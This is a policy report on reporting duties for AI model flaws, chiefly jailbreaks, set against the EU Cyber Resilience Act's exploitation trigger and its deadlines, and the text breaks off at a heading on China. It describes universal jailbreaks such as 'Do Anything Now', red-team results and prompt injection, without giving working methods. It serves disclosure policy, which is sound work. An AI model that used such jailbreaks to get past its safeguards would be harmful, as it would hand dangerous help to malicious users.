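# Discovered versus Exploited Flaws: When Should a Duty to Report AI Model Weaknesses Begin?

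## What counts as a flaw in an AI model, and at which points could a duty to report it begin?

Many product safety and cybersecurity laws require companies to tell a public authority about dangerous weaknesses in their products. Each such law needs a reporting trigger, the event that starts the duty. A discovery trigger starts it when the developer learns that a flaw exists, while an exploitation trigger starts it only when there is evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. The European Union chose an exploitation trigger for its Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and hardware products whose reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. It is less clear which trigger would suit AI models, where much of the concern is about prompts that get a model to give help its developer meant to withhold.

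Suppose that on a Monday a university researcher finds a prompting method that makes a widely used AI model answer almost any request it would normally refuse, including requests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. She has told no one, and nobody has any evidence that a criminal knows the method. On Tuesday she writes to the developer, whose engineers repeat her result by the evening. Under a discovery trigger, the developer now owes the authority a report. Under an exploitation trigger, it owes nothing until signs of misuse appear, and if it repairs the weakness quietly, the authority may never hear of it. That may be a good outcome, but it is a worse one if the same weakness affects other companies' models or somebody else found the method first. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that has taken reports of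 software flaws since 1988, warns, "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too."

### Vulnerabilities, safeguards and jailbreaks

Security engineers call a weakness of this general kind a vulnerability. CERT/CC defines the term as any condition or behaviour that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. BSA, a trade association of software companies, ties the term more closely to computers, defining it as a weakness that an attacker can use to compromise the integrity, availability or confidentiality of systems or data. An exploit is the program or sample code that takes advantage of the weakness. A vulnerability can exist without an exploit, and an exploit can exist without an attack, so a law can start the duty to report at different points.

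The researcher's finding doesn't fit BSA's definition well, because a model that explains how to make a weapon has leaked nobody's data and is still running normally. For cases like this, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed the wider term "flaw", meaning any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. That definition covers the researcher's finding, but it also covers a customer-service chatbot that recites poetry, so a legal duty would need a narrower one.

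The narrower class is safeguard failures. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from UK AISI, the British government institute that tests AI models, describes misuse safeguards as technical interventions developers use to prevent people from eliciting harmful information or actions. Developers usually combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (smaller AI systems that inspect requests and answers and block suspicious ones), and review past use for patterns of abuse.

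A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. Minor jailbreaks unblock only material that the safeguards were blocking out of caution. Narrow harmful jailbreaks unblock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks unblock a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

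Definitions of "universal" differ somewhat, so a statute that used the word would have to define it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, even on unrelated subjects. Its example is "Do Anything Now", a text from ChatGPT's early days that unlocked help with hacking, weapons and prohibited sexual content. In May 2025, Anthropic was most concerned about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive answers to most questions within one domain. A text that draws vague, partly wrong answers on many forbidden topics would meet the CNAS definition but not Anthropic's.

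Many known jailbreaks come from red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The effort required varies widely. CNAS reports that UK AISI needed six hours in April 2026 to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming had produced only narrower jailbreaks against a defence that Anthropic described in January 2026.

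### Who tells whom

People who argue about "reporting" flaws often have different duties in mind. A finder may have to tell the developer, a developer may have to tell an authority, and either may have to tell the public. Coordinated disclosure, the custom in software, mainly combines the first and last of these duties. The finder tells the vendor privately and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. This replaced what *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) calls full disclosure, in which the finder published at once, sometimes without warning the vendor. Most software companies now follow the coordinated order. In 242 (77.56%) of the timelines studied in *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), the vendor released a fix before telling the public, on average just under 17 days earlier.

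For AI models, the first step in reporting, from finder to developer, is already unreliable. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found that 36% of 264 vendors offered no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Even when a reporting address exists, a report may get no meaningful response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper sent in October 2025 to the safety address of SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A duty triggered by discovery depends on this first step, because the developer's deadline runs from the moment it knows enough to count as aware of the flaw.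 Lawmakers would have to decide whether an unopened email is enough.

The choice between discovery and exploitation concerns the second duty, the developer's duty to report to an authority. Some companies make such reports voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, has promised to notify government counterparts when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. Finders often aren't free to report to the authority themselves. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the programmes in which developers pay for jailbreaks almost always come with non-disclosure agreements that indefinitely bar the finder from telling governments or other developers, though they single out Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks as an exception. Where such an agreement holds and the developer has no duty to report, the authority may not learn of the flaw.

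Telling the public is riskier than either of the other two. CERT/CC points out that telling people about a problem without offering a way to fix it can give an adversary the advantage. That is a strong reason against publishing the Monday jailbreak on Tuesday, but a much weaker one against reporting it confidentially to a government office. Confidential reports can still leak. The testing organisation FAR.AI gave frontier companies an unredacted version of *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) before release, offers the same version to government bodies on request, and left the operational details of successful jailbreaks out of the public version.

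### The points at which a duty could begin

A legislator could attach the duty to report to any of several events between a flaw's creation and the damage it does. The table lists these events in their most natural order and shows what an authority could still do if it learned of the flaw at each point. Some of these actions come from tasks that authorities already have or that have been proposed for them. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, as *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* summarises it, tasks each national CSIRT (computer security incident response team) with contacting affected vendors, assisting people who report vulnerabilities and negotiating disclosure timetables. CNAS wants American agencies to take in jailbreak reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other models and match the response to the severity.

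| Event | Who can know | What an authority could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw exists | Possibly nobody | Test models before release and follow the general state of attack and defence; it can do nothing about this flaw in particular |
| Someone finds it | The finder | If the finder comes forward, locate the right people at each affected developer and help agree a timetable |
| The developer confirms it | Finder and developer | Reproduce it, try it on other models, judge its severity, test the fix, ask for limits on access in the meantime |
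| The method becomes public | Anyone | Warn other developers, press for a fast fix or restricted access, help likely targets to strengthen their defences |
| A malicious actor uses it | The actor, and the developer if its monitoring works | Help trace the user, warn intended victims, press for an immediate block |
| Harm follows | Victims, then police and emergency services | Limit the damage, investigate, prevent a repetition |

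The first event, the existence of a flaw, cannot serve as the trigger for a duty to report. According to Computer Weekly's report on UK AISI's December 2025 findings, every system the institute had tested was open to some kind of bypass. A duty that began when a flaw existed would therefore bind every developer all the time and give the authority no new information.

At the other end, the point at which "a malicious actor uses it" is hard to determine. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* models a software flaw's history as six events, including the vendor's awareness, the publication of an exploit and the observation of attacks. It omits the creation of a working exploit because outsiders can rarely see it and nearly always infer it later, from publication or an attack. In practice, a duty triggered by exploitation would therefore begin when there is evidence of use, possibly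 long after the use began. The model also treats exploit publication and observed attacks as separate events and assumes no causal link between them. Investigators may find an unpublished exploit after an attack, and a published exploit may go unused.

The table shows the usual order of events, but the order can vary. A criminal could have found the researcher's jailbreak the month before and started using it. Malicious use would then have come before the developer's confirmation, without any defender knowing. If the developer had reported the jailbreak on Tuesday, the authority could at least have asked it to search its records for earlier use.

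The most useful action is possible when the developer confirms the flaw, because the method is still secret as far as anyone knows and there is time to check whether it works on other models. This matters for jailbreaks because one method may work on several companies' models, and a developer that has fixed its own has no strong reason to warn its rivals. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a system for reporting AI flaws, singles out flaws that affect several AI systems at once as a particular difficulty for coordinated disclosure. If the jailbreak works on only one model and the developer fixes it within days, an early report gives the authority little more than better information about how often such flaws occur. The authority also needs staff who can reproduce and assess jailbreaks.

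### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

A programmer who finds a bug can usually identify the faulty lines, correct them and release a new version. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that software vulnerabilities are generally more straightforward to discover and patch than jailbreaks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, machine-learning models are shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, so their weaknesses are often harder to identify precisely than those of ordinary software, yet can be easy to exploit.

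Prompt injection, a related weakness in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, shows the same contrast. The Record quotes a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that compares it with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Programmers can prevent SQL injection properly with a known technique, but there may never be a proper remedy for prompt injection.

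A jailbreak also usually has variants that work with slightly different wording, so blocking one exact text achieves very little. Developers respond by making the safeguards more sensitive, so that they catch similar requests, including some harmless ones. Anthropic calls the zone of probably harmless requests that it deliberately blocks a "safety margin", and says that it made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon reported a way round the model's safeguards that month, Anthropic trained a new classifier. It says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% is the company's own figure and applies to the reported technique, so it is weak evidence about variants that nobody has tried yet. An authority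 that presses a developer to fix a jailbreak is therefore also asking ordinary programmers to put up with more refusals.

There is disagreement about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google holds that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because repairs need long-term work across several disciplines. They reply that companies can usually implement a fix once they know of a jailbreak, and that some methods block a whole class from a few examples. Both sides may be right about different kinds of fix. Closing one reported jailbreak can take days, while the strongest safeguards that FAR.AI tested for *AI Security Leaderboard* appear to have taken more than a year of repeated improvement. Some cases fall in between. Anthropic's draft severity scale, for example, allows a higher rating for jailbreaks with no near-term mitigation.

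Developers can often fix jailbreaks without announcing them, unlike bugs in installed software. People who run installed software have to hear about a patch before they can apply it, so the vendor must tell its customers and, in effect, attackers. CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction* notes that the provider of a hosted service can deploy a fix as soon as it is ready, with no need for the public to know. Most people use the leading models as hosted services, and the developers of those models can change a classifier overnight. Developers of downloadable models cannot fix the copies already on other people's machines this way.

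The variants also raise the question of what counts as a new flaw. Suppose the developer blocks the researcher's jailbreak on Wednesday, and on Friday she gets through again with altered wording. For software, an established public catalogue distinguishes vulnerabilities by giving each its own CVE number. The catalogue contains some machine-learning entries, but *FLARE-AI* finds that the existing system lacks precedent for many cases specific to machine learning. A discovery trigger for jailbreaks would need its own rule on whether Friday's version is a new flaw with a new deadline or the old one still open.

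## What does the EU Cyber Resilience Act require, and what does "actively exploited" mean?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) largely avoids the problem of counting variants, because its duty to report a flaw begins when an attacker exploits it. A company can know of fifty weaknesses in its product without having to report any of them to the authorities, if none has been exploited.

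The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that connect to a device or network, plus any remote processing by the manufacturer that the product needs to work. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an app installed on a phone is such a product, but a web application reached only through a browser usually isn't. This distinction matters for AI models because most of them run on their developers' servers. Most of the Act applies only from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty in Article 14 took effect earlier and includes products that were already on the market.

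### Three kinds of vulnerability

Article 3 of the Act distinguishes three kinds of vulnerability, and the manufacturer's duties differ for each. A plain "vulnerability" is any weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. From December 2027, a manufacturer must fix without delay any vulnerability it knows about, and publish information about it once an update is available. If the vulnerability is in a component made by someone else, the manufacturer must tell the component's maker or maintainer.

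An "exploitable vulnerability" is one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". Manufacturers may not put a product on the market with an exploitable vulnerability that they know about. Under the European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026, flaws that can be exploited only in a laboratory or a simulation fall outside the definition.

A flaw becomes an "actively exploited vulnerability" once there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. These are the only flaws that manufacturers must report to the authorities.

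Under the Act, a manufacturer that discovers a flaw must therefore repair it and warn private parties. Importers and distributors that learn of a vulnerability must tell the manufacturer, and if the product presents a "significant cybersecurity risk" they must also immediately tell the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules. A risk is significant if an incident with severe consequences is highly likely, even if nobody has exploited the flaw. So from December 2027 a shop that resells a router could have to tell an authority about a serious flaw that Article 14 doesn't yet oblige the router's maker to report.

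### The parts of the definition

"Reliable evidence" means more than suspicion, but the Act gives no examples of what is enough. SAFECode, a software industry body, suggests that manufacturers ask whether they have reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited a vulnerability in their product. If they do, SAFECode says they should treat the flaw as potentially actively exploited and assess whether they must report it. This test repeats the Act's wording, so each company must still judge what evidence is reliable.

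The evidence must point to a malicious actor, which excludes security researchers. Under Recital 68 (recitals are the explanatory preamble to an EU law), manufacturers should have no duty to notify vulnerabilities that people discover without malicious intent, through good-faith testing, investigation, correction or disclosure. The duty to report still begins if a criminal later uses a flaw that a researcher found first, because the definition in Article 3 doesn't mention who discovered the flaw, and a recital cannot override an article.

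The researcher's intent also matters when she has no permission. If she tests a flaw on a company's live system without asking and then tells the company what she found, she has not used the flaw maliciously, so the manufacturer does not have to report it. She may still face legal trouble, and recital 75 encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting such researchers.

The Act's definition uses the words "has exploited", so one completed attack is enough. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, instead describes the duty as covering vulnerabilities "known to be currently exploited". A manufacturer that relied on the factsheet alone might think it need not report an attack that ended last month, but under the Act's definition it must. It is less clear whether an attack that the victim's defences stopped counts, but it probably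 doesn't, because Recital 68 describes situations in which a malicious actor's use of a flaw has led to a security breach.

The exploitation must also happen "in a system" whose owner did not permit it. A criminal who only tries an exploit on his own computer, or only offers it for sale, does not meet this condition. Publishing a working method does not meet it either, although publication sharply raises the danger. A manufacturer has nothing to report until there is evidence that someone has used the method against a victim.

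The flaw must be in the manufacturer's own product, which narrows the duty considerably when many products share a component. According to Addleshaw Goddard, under the Commission's final guidance a manufacturer has to report a flaw in a third-party component only if attackers have exploited it in that manufacturer's product. If two companies use the same open-source library and criminals exploit a flaw in it against only the first company's customers, the second company has no duty to report, although its customers may be attacked next. It must still deal with the flaw and tell the library's maintainer, unless the maintainer already knows.

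The definition sets no minimum severity. A minor flaw that a thief has used once against one person qualifies, but a flaw that could give attackers access to every hospital network in Europe does not if there is no evidence of its use. Under Recital 66, any exploited vulnerability counts as a threat to the internal market because most products are sold throughout it.

An earlier definition of "actively exploited", quoted in Industrial Cyber's *Vulnerability handling according to the European Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)*, required reliable evidence of the "execution of malicious code" by "an actor". It might have excluded an intruder who got past a faulty login and copied files without running any code. The final text covers any exploitation, and recital 68 lists weaknesses in identification and authentication as its example. The word "malicious" now describes the actor instead of the code,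 so researchers' demonstrations don't count.

### What the manufacturer must send, and to whom

The duty falls on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. An importer or distributor that sells a product under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. Open-source software stewards, organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to open-source projects, must also report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development.

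Manufacturers file each report once, through the Single Reporting Platform that ENISA runs. The report goes at the same time to ENISA and to one national CSIRT, normally in the country where the company makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. A company with no establishment in the EU reports in the country of its authorised representative or, if it has none, its importer, then its distributor. If it has none of these, it reports in the country where it has the most users.

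Article 14 also has a separate reporting track for severe incidents, which are attacks or failures on the manufacturer's side that put its product at risk. Recital 68 gives the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into the channel a company uses to send security updates. Only the last deadline differs between the two tracks.

| Stage | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
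|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware; names the member states where the company knows the product is available | Within 24 hours of becoming aware; also states whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act |
| Notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware; general nature of the flaw and the exploit, measures the company has taken, measures users can take | Within 72 hours of becoming aware; nature of the incident, initial assessment, the same kinds of measures |
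| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available; severity, impact, the fix, and anything known about the attacker | Within one month after the 72-hour notification; severity, impact, likely cause, mitigation |

The last deadline for an exploited vulnerability falls 14 days after a remedy becomes available. If the manufacturer never produces one, the 14 days never start, though the CSIRT can ask for an intermediate report.

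The incident track also covers incidents that have not yet caused harm. An incident is severe if it is "capable of" damaging the product's ability to protect sensitive data or important functions, or of leading to malicious code in the product or in a user's systems. A manufacturer could therefore have to report an intruder who gains access to the update channel and does nothing with it, but not an unexploited flaw with the same potential.

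Once a manufacturer becomes aware of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, it must inform the affected users and, where appropriate, all users. If it doesn't inform them in time, the CSIRT may do so itself. In its March draft, the European Commission interprets this duty as proportionate, meaning that a company may restrict technical details to the customers concerned, especially where publication would help attackers.

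### When does a manufacturer "become aware"?

All the early deadlines run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware, a phrase the Act leaves undefined. The Commission addressed it in guidance adopted on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the test is that a manufacturer is aware once it has made an initial assessment and has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a note from another law firm, adds that the guidance isn't legally binding. The guidance aligns the test with the EU's rules on reporting network incidents and personal data breaches, so a company that has to report one attack under several laws can use the same idea of awareness for each.

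Under the March draft, a company that notices something suspicious, or hears of it from a customer, an authority, a journalist or a private individual, must assess the event immediately. The company counts as aware only once the assessment reaches reasonable certainty, which may happen at the outset in some cases and take some time in others.

Under this test, a customer's message that someone broke into a machine running the product would probably not be enough. System logs showing that the intruder used the flaw would be enough. If an anonymous online post claimed a successful attack, the company would have to look for supporting evidence before reporting or dismissing it. Reasonable certainty is less than proof, and the 24-hour warning requires very little information, so a company can report while it is still investigating.

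The test sets no fixed time limit on the initial assessment. A company that takes two weeks to examine a customer's logs gets a later deadline than one that takes two hours, and the main safeguard is that the Commission insists on prompt action. A company could also avoid becoming aware of exploitation by not looking for it. Sorena, a vendor that summarises the Act's requirements, reports that the Commission's FAQ does not require any particular monitoring channels.

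Authorities may find it hard to prove that a report was late. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from an unofficial guide to the Act, notes that the reporting platform opened on 11 September without a field for when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw. ENISA plans to add the field in a later release. Until then, anyone checking whether a report met the 24-hour deadline has to rely on the manufacturer's own records.

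The duty starts on 11 September 2026. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer need not report exploitation it knew about before that date. If it knew only of the flaw before then and learned of the exploitation afterwards, it must report. The duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product, when its duty to fix flaws has ended.

### One flaw from discovery to patch

Suppose a company in Munich sells a file-transfer program across the EU. In March 2027 the company learns from a researcher about a weakness in the program's login, and its engineers confirm it the same day. The company releases a patch in July.

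| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the company owes under Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | The researcher reports the flaw and the company confirms it | Nothing |
| 2 June | An intruder uses the flaw to copy records from a Dutch hospital | Nothing, because the company doesn't know |
| 14 June, 09:00 | The hospital tells the company that it suspects the program | No report yet, but an immediate assessment |
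| 15 June, 15:00 | Logs show that the intruder came in through the March flaw | The deadlines start, and so does the duty to inform users |
| 16 June, 15:00 | The company is still investigating | Early warning due |
| 18 June, 15:00 | The company is working on a patch | Notification due |
| 6 July | The company releases the patch | The 14 days for the final report start |
| 20 July | Most customers have installed the patch | Final report due |

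For 98 days the company knows about the flaw but does not have to report it to the authorities. A malicious actor first uses it 13 days before that period ends. An authority that received a report in March could have asked whether similar programs had the same weakness, or warned hospitals to restrict access to the login page. But the report might equally have concerned a flaw that nobody ever used.

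The final report could be due earlier than the table shows, because the 14 days start when "a corrective or mitigating measure" is available. If the company sent its customers a setting on 18 June that blocked the attack, that would seem to count as a mitigating measure, and the report would be due on 2 July, before the patch exists.

If the same events happened in 2028, the Act's requirement to remedy vulnerabilities without delay would apply, and the company would have to justify taking almost four months over a confirmed login flaw. By May it might be in breach of that duty without yet having to report the flaw.

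### Fines

A manufacturer that breaks the reporting requirements in Article 14 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaches of the Act's core security requirements. Small companies and microenterprises face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline, and open-source stewards face no fines at all. Notification does not in itself increase the notifier's liability.

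The start date for these fines is less clear. Article 71 of the Act brings forward only Article 14 and the chapter on the bodies that assess products, so on a literal reading the article on penalties doesn't apply until 11 December 2027. If that reading is right, the Munich company could break the law by missing every deadline in the table without facing the Act's own fines.

### Voluntary reports

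Article 15 makes reporting unexploited flaws voluntary. Manufacturers and anyone else may tell a CSIRT or ENISA about any vulnerability or cyber threat. They may also report incidents and near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but didn't. Both the Munich company and the researcher could use this route in March. A customer whose defences stopped an attempted break-in could report it as a near miss.

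The Act gives some protection to those who report voluntarily. The CSIRT and ENISA must keep the information confidential, and a report does not impose new obligations on the person who sends it. However, a CSIRT may deal with mandatory notifications first. If somebody other than the manufacturer reports a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the CSIRT must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. The manufacturer would then have to assess the report, and its 24-hour reporting period could begin soon after.

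The voluntary channel appears to be starting later than the mandatory one. Article 71 does not bring Article 15 forward, so formally Article 15 too would apply only from December 2027. ENISA's factsheet describes the platform as a tool for manufacturers and open-source stewards to meet their obligations, and does not cover voluntary reports. In the meantime, researchers can still report to a CSIRT through its coordinating role under NIS2, and they can ask to remain anonymous. The Munich researcher could therefore report to the German CSIRT in March 2027 even if the platform does not accept her report.

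### When the authorities may delay sharing

A CSIRT that receives a notification must pass it on without delay to the CSIRTs of the other countries where the product is available. Details of an exploited flaw with no patch may therefore reach many offices within days. Article 16 allows exceptions for this reason, but they affect only what the authorities do with a report. The manufacturer's deadlines stay the same.

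In exceptional circumstances, particularly at the manufacturer's request, the CSIRT that first receives a notification may delay sharing it with the other CSIRTs. The delay must be justified on cybersecurity grounds and last no longer than strictly necessary. Recital 70 gives two examples: an ongoing coordinated disclosure, and a case where the manufacturer expects to provide a remedy shortly and immediate sharing would do more harm than good. The CSIRT must immediately tell ENISA about the delay, explain why, and indicate when it will share the notification. If the CSIRT learned of the exploited flaw through a coordinated disclosure, it may also wait for the consent of the parties involved.

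ENISA still has the full notification in those cases. In "particularly exceptional circumstances", the Act also restricts what ENISA receives. The manufacturer must indicate one of three things: that attackers have exploited the flaw only in the country where the manufacturer is reporting, that wider sharing would probably reveal information whose disclosure is against that country's essential interests, or that sharing itself poses an imminent high cybersecurity risk. ENISA then learns only that a notification exists, what kind of product and exploit it concerns, and that someone has raised security grounds. If ENISA still sees a systemic risk, it must recommend that the CSIRT release the full notification.

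Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881 sets out the detailed conditions for delay. It was adopted on 11 December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting obligations. In the example, the Munich company could mark its notification of 18 June as highly sensitive and ask the German CSIRT not to share it with other national CSIRTs until the patch came out on 6 July. The German CSIRT would have to weigh that request against the interests of other hospitals that might be able to protect themselves if their national CSIRTs knew.

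The Act does not require early statistics on how often companies report or how often CSIRTs delay sharing notifications. ENISA must deliver its first technical report on trends in the notifications by 11 September 2028, and another every two years after that. By the same date, the Commission must report on how well the platform works and how much delays have affected the timely sharing of notifications.

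## Why did the EU choose exploitation as the trigger, and what does experience with software show?

The Cyber Resilience Act used an exploitation trigger from its first draft to its final text. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published the first draft on 15 September 2022. The Council of the EU, where national governments sit, and the European Parliament then amended it and negotiated a common version. Their main dispute over reporting was which authority should receive the reports.

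### From the first draft to the final text

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) justified the law with attacks that had already happened. The WannaCry worm of 2017 exploited a flaw in Windows and affected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Attackers also used Kaseya's network administration software to attack more than 1,000 companies, forcing a supermarket chain to close all its 500 shops in Sweden. The Commission blamed widespread flaws that manufacturers did not fix consistently, and a lack of information that kept buyers from choosing secure products or using them safely. Most of the draft therefore dealt with how manufacturers design and repair products, and only a small part with the reporting duty.

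Article 11 of the draft, as reproduced in *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), gave manufacturers 24 hours to notify ENISA of any actively exploited vulnerability in their products. The notification had to include details of the flaw, and ENISA would then forward it to the national CSIRTs concerned unless it had justified security grounds for holding it back.

The draft's recitals, collected in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)454*, justify this duty on the grounds that CSIRTs and market surveillance authorities need the information to do their work. The recitals also call any exploited flaw a threat to the internal market, as recital 66 of the final Act does. Most of this reasoning applies to a serious unexploited flaw too, and the recitals on reporting don't explain why the duty leaves such flaws out.

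The Commission most likely chose exploitation as the trigger to protect coordinated disclosure. Recital 36 of the draft asks manufacturers to adopt policies for diagnosing and fixing a flaw before anyone gives its details to third parties or the public. Recital 34 invites them to enter flaws in a European database once fixed. A duty to report on discovery would have broken the confidentiality between finder and manufacturer for every flaw, whereas the exploitation trigger breaks it only when an attacker already knows about the flaw.

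National governments began discussing the draft within a week of its publication, and reporting was among the topics they thought needed more work. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), their negotiating mandate of 13 July 2023, kept the exploitation trigger but changed where reports would go. According to The Record's *EU governments reject requiring manufacturers to report vulnerabilities to central cyber agency*, manufacturers would report to the CSIRT in their own country, which would warn CSIRTs in other countries through a platform. The mandate also allowed CSIRTs to delay sharing a notification, as the final Act does.

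Parliament's industry committee backed its own version on 19 July by 61 votes to 1, with 10 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council ready to start interinstitutional negotiations* reports. Agence Europe later described the remaining disagreement, in which Parliament wanted ENISA to receive the reports and the governments wanted to keep control through their CSIRTs.

The governments largely won when the two sides reached a deal on 30 November 2023. The European Union's announcement said national authorities would receive reports first and ENISA would have a stronger role. During the negotiations, The Record pointed out that ENISA had just over 100 employees, and that it was unclear whether the new route would answer fears of an agency stockpiling information about ongoing attacks. The final Act, however, gives ENISA access to each report at the same time as the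 national office in all but exceptional cases.

### The open letter of October 2023

Many security specialists thought that even an exploitation trigger would put too many secrets in government hands. In June 2023 EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, published an open letter making this objection, *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less*. On 3 October a group of individual experts repeated it in a letter to Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible; Carme Artigas, the Spanish minister's deputy; and Nicola Danti, the member of Parliament in charge of the file.

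EFF, the American digital rights organisation, counted 56 signatories. They included Vint Cerf, a Google vice president and one of the designers of the internet; Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre; Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia; Ron Deibert, whose Citizen Lab in Toronto investigates government spyware; and Katie Moussouris, co-editor of the international standard on vulnerability disclosure. Staff of HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Intigriti, companies that run reward programmes for people who report flaws, also signed. Those companies had a commercial interest in the argument because they would lose business if researchers reported less, but many of the other signatories had no such interest.

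The *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), posted on the website of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, sets out three fears. The first is that dozens of agencies would hold a running list of unpatched flaws, because manufacturers can rarely repair a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. The signatories thought the agencies could do little with this list to protect anyone, while attackers would have a strong reason to steal it. They added that a skilled person can reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it exists.

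Governments have lost such secrets before. WannaCry, the Commission's own example, spread with the help of an attack tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. The Act's early warning requires much less information than a working attack tool contains. A stolen notice naming a product and the type of flaw would show an attacker where to look, but the attacker would still have to find the flaw, so the theft of a single notice is less serious than the theft of an exploit.

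The signatories also feared that governments would use the reports for spying. The draft did not restrict offensive use, and the signatories wrote that almost no member state had a transparent mechanism for overseeing such use. EFF warned that governments might add the reported flaws to their offensive arsenals.

The last fear was that mandatory reporting would discourage research. If every disclosure led to many notifications to governments, manufacturers might become less willing to receive reports and researchers less willing to make them. This is a better argument against a discovery trigger than against an exploitation trigger, under which a manufacturer does not have to notify the authorities when a researcher reports a flaw that nobody has attacked. The worry made more sense in 2023, because the wording then under discussion did not clearly separate researchers who demonstrate a flaw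 from criminals who use it.

The signatories wanted the legislators to delete the duty or, failing that, to revise it in four ways.

| What the signatories asked for | What the final Act does |
|---|---|
| Require reports only once a remedy is public, within 72 hours of its release | Keeps the warning 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware, with or without a remedy |
| Forbid agencies to use or share the flaws for intelligence, surveillance or offence | Demands confidentiality and secure handling; the recitals on reporting contain no ban on offensive use |
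| Exclude flaws that only good-faith researchers have exploited | Requires a malicious actor, and recital 68 excludes finds made in good faith |
| Make the ISO/IEC 29147 standard on disclosure the baseline | Asks manufacturers for coordinated disclosure policies; the recitals on reporting do not name the standard |

The final text clearly meets only the request about good-faith research. The version published by the Council of the European Union also lets a CSIRT delay sharing a report, which partly addresses the fear about a store of flaws. But the governments had written this option into their mandate in July, almost three months before the letter, so the letter can't have been its origin, though it may have helped to keep it there during the negotiations.

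The signatories' request to wait for a remedy amounts to a third kind of trigger, later than discovery and often later than exploitation. It would keep almost all unpatched flaws out of government files. It would also delay warnings about attacks. In the earlier example, the Munich company learned on 15 June 2027 that an intruder had used its flaw against a hospital, and it released a patch on 6 July. On the signatories' terms, its report would have been due on 9 July, 24 days after it learned of the attack. Other hospitals could already have installed the patch by then, so authorities could have used the report for statistics but not as a warning.

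Under the delegated regulation that the European Commission (2026) adopted to supplement the Act, a CSIRT may briefly hold back a notification if a remedy is close. The text in Springlex (2026) sets the limit at 72 hours, after which the CSIRT must share the notification if no effective remedy has arrived. The Munich company's patch was 18 days away when it sent its notification, so this ground would not have covered the whole wait. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) lists other grounds for delay, including doubts about whether a receiving CSIRT can keep the information secure and a breach of the reporting platform itself. Legislators therefore took the danger of a leak seriously, but they responded by limiting who receives a report and when, rather than by making the duty start later.

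### China's duty to report every discovery

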